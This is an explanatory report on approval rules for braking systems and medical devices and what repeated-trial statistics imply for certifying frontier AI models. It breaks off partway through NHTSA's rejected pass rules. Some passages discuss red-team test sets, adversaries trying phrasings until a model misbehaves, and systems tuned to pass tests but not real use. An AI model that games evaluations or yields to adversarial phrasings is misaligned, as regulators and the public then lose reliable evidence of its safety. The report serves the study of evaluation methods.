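# What Repeated-Trial Approval Rules for Vehicles and Medical Devices Imply for Certifying Frontier AI Models

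## How vehicles, medical devices and AI models are approved

In product approval, a public authority, or a body working under its rules, decides whether a product is safe enough to sell. Cars, medical devices and aircraft all go through some form of approval. For simple mechanical products, one test can settle a lot. If a seat-belt anchorage holds or tears out under the stated load, a second one from the same factory will very probably do the same. Many newer products behave less predictably. An automatic emergency braking system, which brakes a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision, may stop the car short of an obstacle in one test and let the car hit it in the next.

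Regulators can test such products repeatedly and apply a pass rule, such as "five passes out of seven" or "no failures", to decide from the results whether to approve them. A scenario is one fixed test set-up, such as one speed, load and target. A trial is one run of a test, and it ends in a pass or a failure. The failure rate is the probability that a single trial or use ends in failure.

General-purpose AI models also give varying results. Several groups have proposed that an authority or an independent body certify them, that is, formally state that a model meets a given requirement. Vehicle and device regulators already issue such statements or oversee the companies that do.

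### Type approval

Europe, Japan and many other countries control new vehicles through type approval. Before a product goes on sale, an authority decides from tests of a representative specimen whether the design meets the rules. The approval then covers every unit the manufacturer builds to that design. The *1958 Agreement concerning the Adoption of Uniform Technical Prescriptions for Wheeled Vehicles* (1958), a treaty under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), extends this system across borders. The authorities of one member country check and declare that a vehicle or part conforms to a given regulation, and other member countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. The manufacturer therefore does not have to repeat the tests in each of those countries.

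The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) divides vehicle approval among several parties. The manufacturer applies for approval and is responsible for every aspect of it, even where another firm designed the part. It sends the national approval authority a folder of data and drawings that identifies the type to be approved. A technical service, usually a testing laboratory that the authority has designated, runs the tests. The authority then grants or refuses the certificate.

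The specimen must be representative of the type. Where the rules give a range of values for a test condition, the technical service may pick any of them, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a product to one known value. The authority and the technical service may also inspect any software and algorithms they consider necessary. Computer simulation can replace some physical tests if the authority agrees.

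A manufacturer may apply for approval of a type in only one member state, and may not take a refused type to another state's authority. This matters more for products whose results vary from trial to trial, because a manufacturer with unlimited new attempts could eventually get a mediocre design approved by chance. The authority must also refuse a type that meets every listed requirement if it finds that the type still poses a serious safety risk.

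Testing one specimen is informative about the other units only if the factory keeps building the same thing. Regulators call this conformity of production. The older wording in the UNECE treaty put the duty on the manufacturer, who had to certify that each product on the market was identical to the approved one. Under the European Union rules the authority checks the factory's arrangements before it grants approval, and afterwards it tests samples from the factory at whatever interval the specific regulation sets, or at least once every three years if none is set. If production has drifted from the approved type, the authority must see that the manufacturer corrects it or withdraw the approval. The manufacturer must also report any change to the approved particulars, and the authority decides whether the change needs only new paperwork, further tests or a new approval. (Market surveillance,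 in which authorities test products already on sale, is a separate check.)

### Self-certification in the United States

The United States uses self-certification for vehicles instead of type approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards but does not certify that any vehicle meets them. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the manufacturer certifies its own product and must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. The United Nations (1959) treaty text treats self-certification as the one generally known alternative to type approval, and describes it as certification "without any preliminary administrative control".

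NHTSA's compliance office tests vehicles and equipment at random after manufacturers have certified them. A manufacturer that discovers a violation has to notify the agency and the owners and provide a remedy. Civil penalties can reach $27,168 for each violation. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-standing position that the published test procedures apply to the agency's own compliance tests, so a manufacturer can base its certificate on simulations or engineering analysis, at its own risk.

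Under type approval, the manufacturer and the authority both know before sale whether the specimen passed. Under self-certification, the manufacturer has to predict how its vehicles will do in tests that the agency may run years later on a car the agency chooses. A design that passes most of the time is therefore much riskier for a manufacturer that self-certifies, so it has reason to build in a wide margin.

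### Premarket review of medical devices

For medical devices, by contrast, the company produces the evidence and the authority examines it before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this review, and its depth depends on the device's risk. Many low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review. For most moderate-risk devices, the company must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need full premarket approval, for which the company must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies. In the European Union, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to do a comparable job for all but the lowest-risk devices. The evidence for a continuous glucose sensor, which a person with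 diabetes wears on the skin, comes largely from volunteers who wear the sensor while clinical staff draw their blood and measure its glucose with a reference instrument. Each trial is one pair of readings, and the sensor passes the trial if the two agree within a stated margin.

### Why the same test can give different results

In 2023 tests, NHTSA had a car follow another at 80 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, and the car in front then braked. The nominal speeds and gap were the same in every trial. NHTSA (2024) reported that one model avoided contact in every trial, while another avoided it in two out of five.

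Small physical differences between test runs can change the result. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, pointed out that road friction falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to about 0.92 at 50°C, and estimated that this changes stopping distance on a given surface by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. Brake wear, dust and passing clouds add to the variation. The system's own timing does too. In NHTSA research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment of braking relative to the predicted collision varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers about 1.7 metres in that time, which can easily be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

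Newer cars still have this problem. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reported that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency proposed moving the main deadline for its braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031.

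A glucose sensor's accuracy varies for biological as well as mechanical reasons. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level lags blood glucose by several minutes, so a sensor that is accurate when blood glucose is steady can be wrong when the level is rising fast. Individual sensors also differ slightly, and pressure on the skin during sleep can produce a falsely low reading.

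Much of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After a dangerous request, a model might assign a probability of 97 per cent to openings that lead to a refusal and 3 per cent to openings that lead to compliance. About three in every hundred identical trials would then lead to compliance, and a tester who tried the request once would most likely see a refusal. Developers can set the software to take the most probable token every time, but even this does not always make the output repeatable. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding, which occasionally changes which of two almost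 equally probable tokens ranks first.

### Random variation and fixed weaknesses

The Alliance wanted the braking standard to allow an occasional failed trial. NHTSA refused, in part because several of the causes of failure the Alliance listed do not change between trials, so repeating the test would not correct for them. The track surface is much the same on the fifth run as on the first, a badly aimed headlamp stays badly aimed, and a test mannequin differs from a real pedestrian in the same way each time.

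Random variation here means the scatter that remains when a tester repeats one scenario as exactly as possible. A fixed weakness shows up every time the condition that triggers it is present. For example, some older glucose sensors read too high after the wearer had taken paracetamol, and a hundred more readings from wearers who had not taken it would not have revealed the problem.

Two hypothetical braking systems show why the distinction matters for a pass rule. Both face ten scenarios that are equally common on the road, and both fail 10 per cent of trials overall. System A fails one trial in ten, at random, in every scenario, while System B fails every trial in one scenario and none in the other nine. If a laboratory picks one scenario at random and runs ten trials of it, System A has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing them all. System B has a 90 per cent chance, which would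 be the same for a thousand trials. Running more trials of one scenario therefore helps to detect System A's failures, but detecting System B's reliably requires testing more scenarios.

For mechanical products, regulators could reasonably get around this by testing the worst case. A faster impact deforms a structure more, so a structure that survives the highest speed will survive the lower ones. Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, argues in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches* that this reasoning fails for programmable systems, because their performance need not get steadily worse as the test gets harder. A braking system may pass the hardest scenario on the list and fail an easier one that nobody thought to include. Seiniger also points to the 2015 emissions scandal, which revealed that manufacturers had designed cars to perform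 during approval tests but not in real driving. Repeating the tests under approval conditions, however often, would not have uncovered this.

Language models have both problems, often together. An unusual phrasing, or a translation into a language rare in the training data, might raise a model's failure rate on some request from one in a thousand to one in two. The outcome still varies at random each time that phrasing is used, but the model's weakness to it persists.

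### How developers and others check frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art, which includes the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their generality makes approval difficult because what counts as a failure depends on the task. An authority can specify what a brake is for, but the same language model may draft a contract, answer a medical question and operate a computer on a user's behalf.

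Developers do most of the checking before release. The three companies just named have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the tests and safeguards for them. Each company selects the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. It usually publishes a summary at launch.

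Outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, also test some models before release, with the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers who allowed deeper access did so through individual contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A vehicle manufacturer, by contrast, cannot negotiate with its technical service over whether a failed test goes in the report. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, so they would benefit from wider access but also know the present arrangements at first hand.

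Conformity of production, which means ensuring that each unit matches the approved design, is mostly not a problem for AI models because copies can be exact. But developers keep changing the model and the software around it after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Type approval requires manufacturers to report design changes to an authority, which can then amend the approval. No authority has issued an approval for frontier models that it could amend in this way.

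The European Union comes closest to a general legal duty to test. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies extra obligations to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial elicitation (deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and order restrictions, but it does not approve models before release. This structure is closer to American self-certification than to European type approval, except that American carmakers certify against a standard with a defined test and result.

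Neither the AI Act nor US federal law requires a frontier model to pass a stated number of trials or to stay below a stated failure rate, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. China is a partial exception. Under a 2024 document from its national cybersecurity standards committee, which guides the security assessment of public chatbots, the provider should sample at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. For questions that the chatbot should refuse, the required refusal rate is 95 per cent. This numerical pass rule mainly covers forbidden, discriminatory or infringing content, and a chatbot could meet it with one unacceptable answer in ten, a rate that few people would accept for help with a biological weapon.

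Brakes are easier to certify than a general AI model in at least two ways. They have one function, and anyone at the track can see whether the car touched the target. The question here is whether a pass rule that works under those conditions could also support a certificate for a general AI model. The answer depends first on how much a run of passed trials can prove.

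## What a series of passed tests proves

A system that has passed every trial might never fail, or it might fail fairly often and have been lucky. Test results cannot rule out luck, but we can calculate how likely a system with a given failure rate would be to pass every trial. As the example of System A showed, ten passes in a row are weak evidence against a failure rate of 10 per cent. But a system with that failure rate has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 trials in a row.

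### From passed trials to a failure rate

The usual tool for these calculations is the binomial model. It assumes that each of n trials fails with the same probability p, the failure rate, and that the result of one trial has no effect on any other. Because the trials are independent, the probability of a particular sequence of results is the product of the probabilities of the separate results. In three trials, the sequence fail, pass, pass has probability p × (1 − p) × (1 − p). The failure could equally have come second or third, so the probability of exactly one failure in three trials is 3p(1 − p)², or about 24 per cent if the failure rate is 10 per cent. For k failures in n trials, the general formula is:

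P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With no failures, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an authority has chosen an acceptable failure rate, meaning the highest failure rate at which it is willing to approve a system. It wants a pass rule under which a system at that rate would have at most a small chance, α (alpha), of passing. If the rule is "no failures", the number of trials must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

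n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent and an α of 5 per cent, the required number of trials is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299. A system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299. If a system does pass them all, the authority can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and ln(0.05) is approximately −3, so the number of trials is about 3/p. Conversely, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. At 30 trials, the rule gives 10 per cent and the exact formula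 gives 9.5 per cent.

A pass rule can also allow some failures, as the United Nations rule on automatic braking does. The authority then chooses n so that the probabilities of zero failures, one failure and so on, up to the permitted number, add up to no more than α. The table shows the number of trials needed for several failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% | Two failures allowed, 95% | No failures, 99% confidence |
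|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 | about 46,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about half as many trials again, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, needs about 45 failure-free runs to rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, compared with 59 at 95 per cent.

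*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts used to test language models. AdvBench, a well-known set, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, and the prompts count as independent trials, the result comfortably rules out a harm rate of 1 per cent. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce the same result 59 per cent of the time. None of the eight test sets Kaur examined had more than 2,100 prompts, which is too few to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent at the usual standard.

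A certificate that covers several requirements needs more trials for each. If an authority tests ten requirements at 95 per cent confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 50 per cent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests a standard remedy of dividing the permitted error among the requirements in advance. If the total is 5 per cent, each of the ten requirements gets 0.5 per cent, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 528 failure-free trials per requirement instead of 299.

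The authority also has to fix the pass rule before it sees any results. Suppose a laboratory plans 29 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 46 trials under a rule that allows one. Each rule on its own gives a system with a 10 per cent failure rate less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, but together they give it about a 7 per cent chance. If the manufacturer can instead take the 29-trial test up to ten times and needs to pass only once, the same system has a 38 per cent chance of approval. Some statistical methods let a tester look at the results at any point and stop, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one of them, but they need somewhat more trials to reach the same bound.

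### Passing a bad system and failing a good one

The calculation so far covers only the risk to the public. A pass rule can result in passing a system that is worse than the authority wants or failing one that is good enough. Inspectors of factory goods call the chances of these two errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

An operating characteristic curve shows both. It plots the probability that a system passes a rule against the system's true failure rate. Each point is calculated by using the binomial formula to add up the probabilities, at one failure rate, of every result the rule accepts. The table gives four points on the curves of three rules. The third rule is a worked example from *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook by NIST, the US standards institute.

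| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 29 trials, no failures | Chance of passing: 61 trials, at most two failures | Chance of passing: 52 trials, at most three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| 5% | 23% | 41% | 74% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 22% |

The 29-trial and 61-trial rules are equally strict towards a system that fails 10 per cent of the time, but a system with a 1 per cent failure rate would fail the 29-trial rule one time in four and the 61-trial rule about one time in forty. The main advantage of requiring no failures is that it takes fewer trials, although it sounds like the more demanding standard. The drawback is that manufacturers have good systems rejected more often. NIST's example is even more lenient towards manufacturers, but it passes the system with a 10 per cent failure rate more than one time in five.

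Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, argues that a requirement with a single threshold causes problems in this kind of test. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, and the tester runs 50 trials and allows two failures. A system that just misses the requirement passes the test about 11 per cent of the time, which seems reasonable, but a system with half the permitted failure rate fails the test 46 per cent of the time.

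Truett advises naming two failure rates, one that should usually pass and one that should usually fail, and choosing an acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each. For rates of 10 and 20 per cent, with a risk of 10 per cent at each, the tester needs 86 trials and can allow 12 failures. Reducing both risks to 5 per cent raises the number of trials to 139. Keeping the risks at 10 per cent but lowering the second rate from 20 to 15 per cent raises it to 288. Whatever the product, it therefore takes many trials to enforce a standard that fails systems only slightly worse than the ones it passes.

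### Pass percentages and confidence bounds

A test report often gives only the percentage of trials that the system passed, and readers cannot tell from it how far this estimate might be from the true pass rate. Ten passes out of ten and 3,000 out of 3,000 are both 100 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the first is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent and the second with a rate of up to about 0.1 per cent. Similarly, 19 passes out of 20 and 950 out of 1,000 are both 95 per cent, but the upper limits on the failure rate are about 22 per cent and a little over 6 per cent.

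These upper limits are confidence bounds. If many laboratories each tested a system and computed a 95 per cent upper bound from the results, at least 95 per cent of their bounds would lie above the true failure rate. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) prefer an upper bound to an estimate for decisions about acceptance. They note that if software is reliable enough to have an even chance of passing a round of tests without failure, the estimated failure rate would be zero half the time, which is dangerously optimistic.

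Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its language model Claude 2, which said that four of 328 held-out prompts (1.2 per cent) had led to a response more harmful than a fixed reference answer. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, which Anthropic could have published without running any more tests.

Once an authority has set an acceptable failure rate, it can write the bound into the rule. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI regulation, under which a system passes if and only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate. The manufacturer can then work out in advance how many trials it will need.

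### What "95 per cent confidence" means

In frequentist statistics, which this section has used so far, "95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent" means that if the failure rate had been above 1 per cent, the chance of seeing results like these would have been below 5 per cent, as Strigini and Littlewood explain. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because frequentist statistics treats the failure rate as a fixed number.

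The difference matters most when bad systems are common. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which 90 fail 10 per cent of trials and ten fail 1 per cent. Under the 29-trial rule, about four of the 90 bad designs pass and about seven of the ten good ones do. More than a third of the approved designs are bad, even though every one passed a test at 95 per cent confidence. If ten designs were bad and 90 were good, fewer than one approved design in a hundred would be bad.

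A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what people know about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. That probability depends on the prior, and the dependence can be heavy after a test with no failures.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8 per cent. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, gives almost exactly the same figure. But a uniform prior means thinking it as likely as not that more than half of all patients will react badly, which no radiologist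 would believe. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. With a prior centred on that rate, and a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's rate was less than five times as high, the upper limit after the same 167 patients falls to 0.11 per cent, a sixteenth of the first figure.

How much a clean result should change someone's mind also depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose someone thinks a language model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts without a harmful answer should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the two rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result would reduce it only to about 44 per cent.

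A frequentist rule is practical for an approval authority because the authority and the manufacturer can agree on what the rule does without agreeing on how good the product probably is. The disadvantage is that the rule does not use other relevant evidence, such as the record of earlier designs. Some researchers seek a compromise through conservative Bayesian methods, which require only a partial statement of prior belief and then assume the least favourable prior that fits it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) presents one such method.

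### From "passed" to "safe in use"

Everything up to this point concerns the failure rate in the test. An authority cares about the failure rate on the road, in the patient or in the hands of the public. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that a sizeable number of developers simply put their failure-free operating hours into the formula and read off a level of reliability. In their view this generally does not work, because the conditions behind the formula do not hold. The argument from a passed test to safe use needs five premises:

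1. The trials resemble use.
2. The trials are independent draws that no opponent has chosen.
3. The item tested is the item used.
4. The tester recognises a failure when it happens.
5. The acceptable failure rate is large enough to test.

If all five are true, the authority can conclude, with the stated confidence, that the failure rate in use is no higher than the acceptable rate.

The formula applies to actual use only if the tester draws the trials from the system's operational profile, the distribution of situations it meets in use, so that common situations come up often and rare ones rarely. Engineers often have good reason to choose trials differently. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests chosen to find faults from tests that sample use to estimate reliability. A set of very hard scenarios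 may be excellent for finding faults, but the percentage of them that a system fails is not its failure rate in use.

Even a small difference between the two distributions can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. Its operating records would normally leave that mode out. If a new user's equipment sends the input that switches the mode on, the software will fail, no matter how long it has run without failure before. Strigini and Littlewood show that a test that leaves out a set of situations can understate the failure rate by at most the share of use that those situations make up. A test that omits 2 per cent of use could therefore understate the failure rate by up to two percentage points, which is 20 times the acceptable rate if that rate is 0.1 per cent.

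The formula can multiply the probabilities together only if the trials are independent. Trials that share a cause of success or failure carry less information than their number suggests. Test sets for language models often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction to show the effect. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 274 independent ones, which is no longer enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent. For the same reason, drawing five responses to each of 328 prompts, as Anthropic did for Claude 2, does not amount to 1,640 independent trials.

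The premise also assumes that no one is searching for failures, because the failure rate is an average over random draws. Road conditions vary without regard to whether a brake will fail, but a person who wants a model to misbehave can try one phrasing after another and keep using whichever works. The average is a poor predictor of how often that person will succeed.

The next premise, that the item stays the same, is needed because the binomial model assumes one failure rate throughout. If a developer changes the system after the test, the old trials provide no direct evidence about the new version's failure rate. The "item" includes everything that affects the result. For a brake, this means the sensors and tyres as well as the software. For a language model, it includes the developer's standing instructions, the filters on its input and output, and any tools it can use. Ladkin and Littlewood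 add that the software should start each trial in the same known state, because memory left over from an earlier run can change what it does.

The formula requires the number of failures that happened, but the tester can count only those that were detected. If the check catches only half of all failures, 299 trials with no detected failure rule out a failure rate of 2 per cent instead of 1. Strigini and Littlewood warn that an incomplete automatic check can accept wrong output. For example, if a program loses an item from a list, a check that never compares the list with the original would miss the error.

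Finally, the acceptable failure rate has to be high enough for a tester to run the necessary number of trials. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure. If a tester can run far fewer trials than the formula requires, the confidence bound is still valid but too high to support approval. Suppose the acceptable rate is one in a million and the system passes all 10,000 trials. The upper bound is about 0.03 per cent, 300 times the acceptable rate. A system that failed a hundred times as often as the authority allows would have had a 37 per cent chance of passing them all.

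## Repeated-trial pass rules for automatic braking

UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in passenger cars and vans, has used a repeated-trial pass rule since January 2021. Countries that apply it can approve a design after a few dozen test runs. The United States chose a stricter rule for its own standard, requiring a car to pass every run, and refused carmakers' requests to relax it. We can use the binomial formula to work out what passing under each rule proves.

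### Paragraph 6.10 of UN Regulation 152

The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the UN text and would make it compulsory for new models from November 2027. The regulation has three categories of test, for car, child pedestrian and cyclist targets, and an authority can grant or refuse approval for each one separately. For passenger cars, the first category has ten scenarios. The test car drives at about 20, 40 and 60 km/h towards a stationary car, and at 30 and 60 km/h towards a car moving at 20 km/h, with each approach tested both lightly loaded and at maximum mass. The pedestrian and bicycle categories have six scenarios each.

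Paragraph 6.10 sets out the pass rule:

1. The laboratory runs each scenario twice.
2. If both runs succeed, the car passes the scenario, and if both fail, it fails. If one of the two fails, the laboratory may run the scenario once more, and the car passes if that run succeeds.
3. Within each category, failed runs may make up at most 10 per cent of all runs for car and pedestrian targets, and at most 20 per cent for bicycles. The total includes the repeats.
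4. The manufacturer and the technical service look for the root cause of every failed run and attach their analysis to the test report. If they cannot trace the failure to a deviation in the test set-up, the technical service may test the car at other speeds.

A car can hit the target and still pass a run. In the bicycle category, a passenger car must avoid contact at speeds up to 38 km/h at either load, but a car that approaches at 60 km/h may hit the bicycle at up to 40 km/h. The failure rate therefore depends on the impact speeds the regulation allows as well as on how well the car brakes.

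The test conditions are also favourable. The road is dry and nearly flat, the air temperature is between 0 and 45°C, the light is good, and the car does not drive towards a low sun. The manufacturer can ask for up to 100 km of ordinary driving beforehand to calibrate the sensors, and for some braking to bed in the brakes. The failure rates calculated below apply only to these conditions.

### How the clause came about

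In July 2019, an informal group of experts proposed a paragraph 6.10 in square brackets, which UN drafters use for text not yet agreed. The international carmakers' association, OICA, supported it that September as "a statistical approach" to evaluating braking systems. The UN working party deleted the paragraph and postponed the question to its next session, according to the session report in *UN R152* (2019), part of GlobalAutoRegs' online archive of vehicle regulations.

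Two documents from the following months give different reasons for allowing repeats. A November paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Light vehicle AEBS* (2019), favours repeating a limited number of failed runs to compensate for external influences on the test. A December draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2019), was meant to address both the robustness of the braking system and the "uncertainties of the test method". The working party adopted a version in February 2020 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R152*, 2020). It took effect on 3 January 2021, and the bicycle tests followed that September, according to the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

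The two reasons call for different treatment of a failed run. If the dummy started moving too late, a repeat replaces a bad measurement. But if the car's software overlooked the dummy, the failure is what the authority is testing for, and a repeat gives the car another chance to pass. Paragraph 6.10 allows the repeat in both cases and counts both failures towards the cap. The root-cause analysis then separates them, and the manufacturer may face tests at other speeds only if the set-up does not explain the failure.

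### How often a braking system passes

Suppose that every run has the same failure rate, p, and that the runs are independent. The car can pass a scenario in two ways. Both of the first two runs succeed with probability (1 − p)². Alternatively, exactly one of them fails and the repeat succeeds, which has probability 2p(1 − p) × (1 − p), or 2p(1 − p)². The total is:

P(pass one scenario) = (1 − p)² × (1 + 2p)

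The rule is very lenient on a single scenario. A system that fails 10 per cent of its runs passes the scenario 97 per cent of the time, and one that fails half of its runs passes 50 per cent of the time.

It becomes stricter over a whole category, partly because there are more scenarios to pass and partly because of the cap. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, a system would pass all ten car-target scenarios 75 per cent of the time if there were no cap. But the cap limits it to two failed runs. Two failures lead to two repeats, so the total is 22 runs, of which 9.1 per cent failed. Three failures in 23 runs would be 13 per cent, which is too many. Adding up the probabilities of zero, one and two failed runs, each in a different scenario, gives:

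P(pass all ten) = (1 − p)²⁰ × (1 + 20p + 180p²)

At a failure rate of 10 per cent, this is 58 per cent. The same method gives the operating characteristic curves for the other two categories.

| True failure rate | Car target: ten scenarios, at most two failed runs | Pedestrian target: six scenarios, at most one failed run | Bicycle target: six scenarios, at most three failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
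| 1% | 99.6% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 88% | 86% | 96% |
| 10% | 58% | 62% | 84% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 49% |
| 30% | 2% | 6% | 20% |

The 10 per cent cap applies to failures observed in the laboratory, so an approved system's true failure rate may be higher than 10 per cent. A system with a true failure rate of 10 per cent passes more often than not. At 95 per cent confidence, a pass in the car category rules out only failure rates above about 25 per cent. The threshold is about 32 per cent for pedestrians and 41 per cent for bicycles.

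The bicycle figure is high partly because repeats count towards the total. If only the 12 planned runs counted, the rule would allow two failures, since three would be 25 per cent. But three failures lead to three repeats, which raises the total to 15 runs, and three out of 15 is exactly 20 per cent, which the rule permits.

A car that needs approval in all three categories faces a harder test. If its failure rate is 5 per cent in every category, it passes all three about 73 per cent of the time. A pass in all three excludes failure rates above about 17 per cent, but an authority would need hundreds of runs to exclude rates above 1 per cent and thousands to exclude rates above 0.1 per cent.

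### When the runs are not alike

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful for a real car. Failure rates probably differ between scenarios, because stopping from 60 km/h is harder than stopping from 20 km/h. Suppose a system fails a quarter of its runs in the four car-target scenarios at 60 km/h and never fails in the other six. Its average failure rate is 10 per cent, but its chance of passing is 45 per cent instead of 58. System B is the extreme case, failing every run of one scenario and none of the others. If that scenario is on the list, System B cannot pass, because both of the first two runs will fail. Paragraph 6.10 is therefore much better at catching a fixed weakness in a listed scenario than at catching scattered random failures.

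Dependence between runs can make the test much weaker. Suppose a system never fails in steady sunlight but fails half of its runs under broken cloud, and test days are equally likely to have either. Its average failure rate is 25 per cent, so the formula puts its chance of passing the car category at about 5 per cent. If the laboratory completes all the runs in one day, the real chance is about 50 per cent, because the system passes whenever the day is sunny. Repeating a run ten minutes later in the same weather does not help.

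The technical service can partly address these problems. It may test at other speeds within the range the car must handle if it considers this justified. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft also includes the UN provisions that allow simulation to replace some of the physical runs with car and pedestrian targets, though at least 30 per cent of the required tests must remain physical. For the ten car-target scenarios, that could mean as few as six of the 20 planned runs, and six runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 39 per cent. Simulated runs add to this evidence only as far as the simulation reproduces the causes of failure in the real car, so the regulation requires the manufacturer to validate it against physical tests. Repeating a simulation that has no random element adds no evidence, because the result will be the same.

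### The American rule that every run must pass

The US standard for automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, has no allowance for a failed run. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024. On the test track, the car must avoid all contact with another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy, at speeds of up to 100 km/h in some scenarios. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and proposed several rules that would let a car fail some runs and still comply. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published that November, lists three of them and rejects them all:

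- the car passes five runs out of seven, similar to the rule in the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), NHTSA's safety ratings for car buyers
- the car passes three runs out of five
- the car passes its first run or, if it fails that one, the next three.

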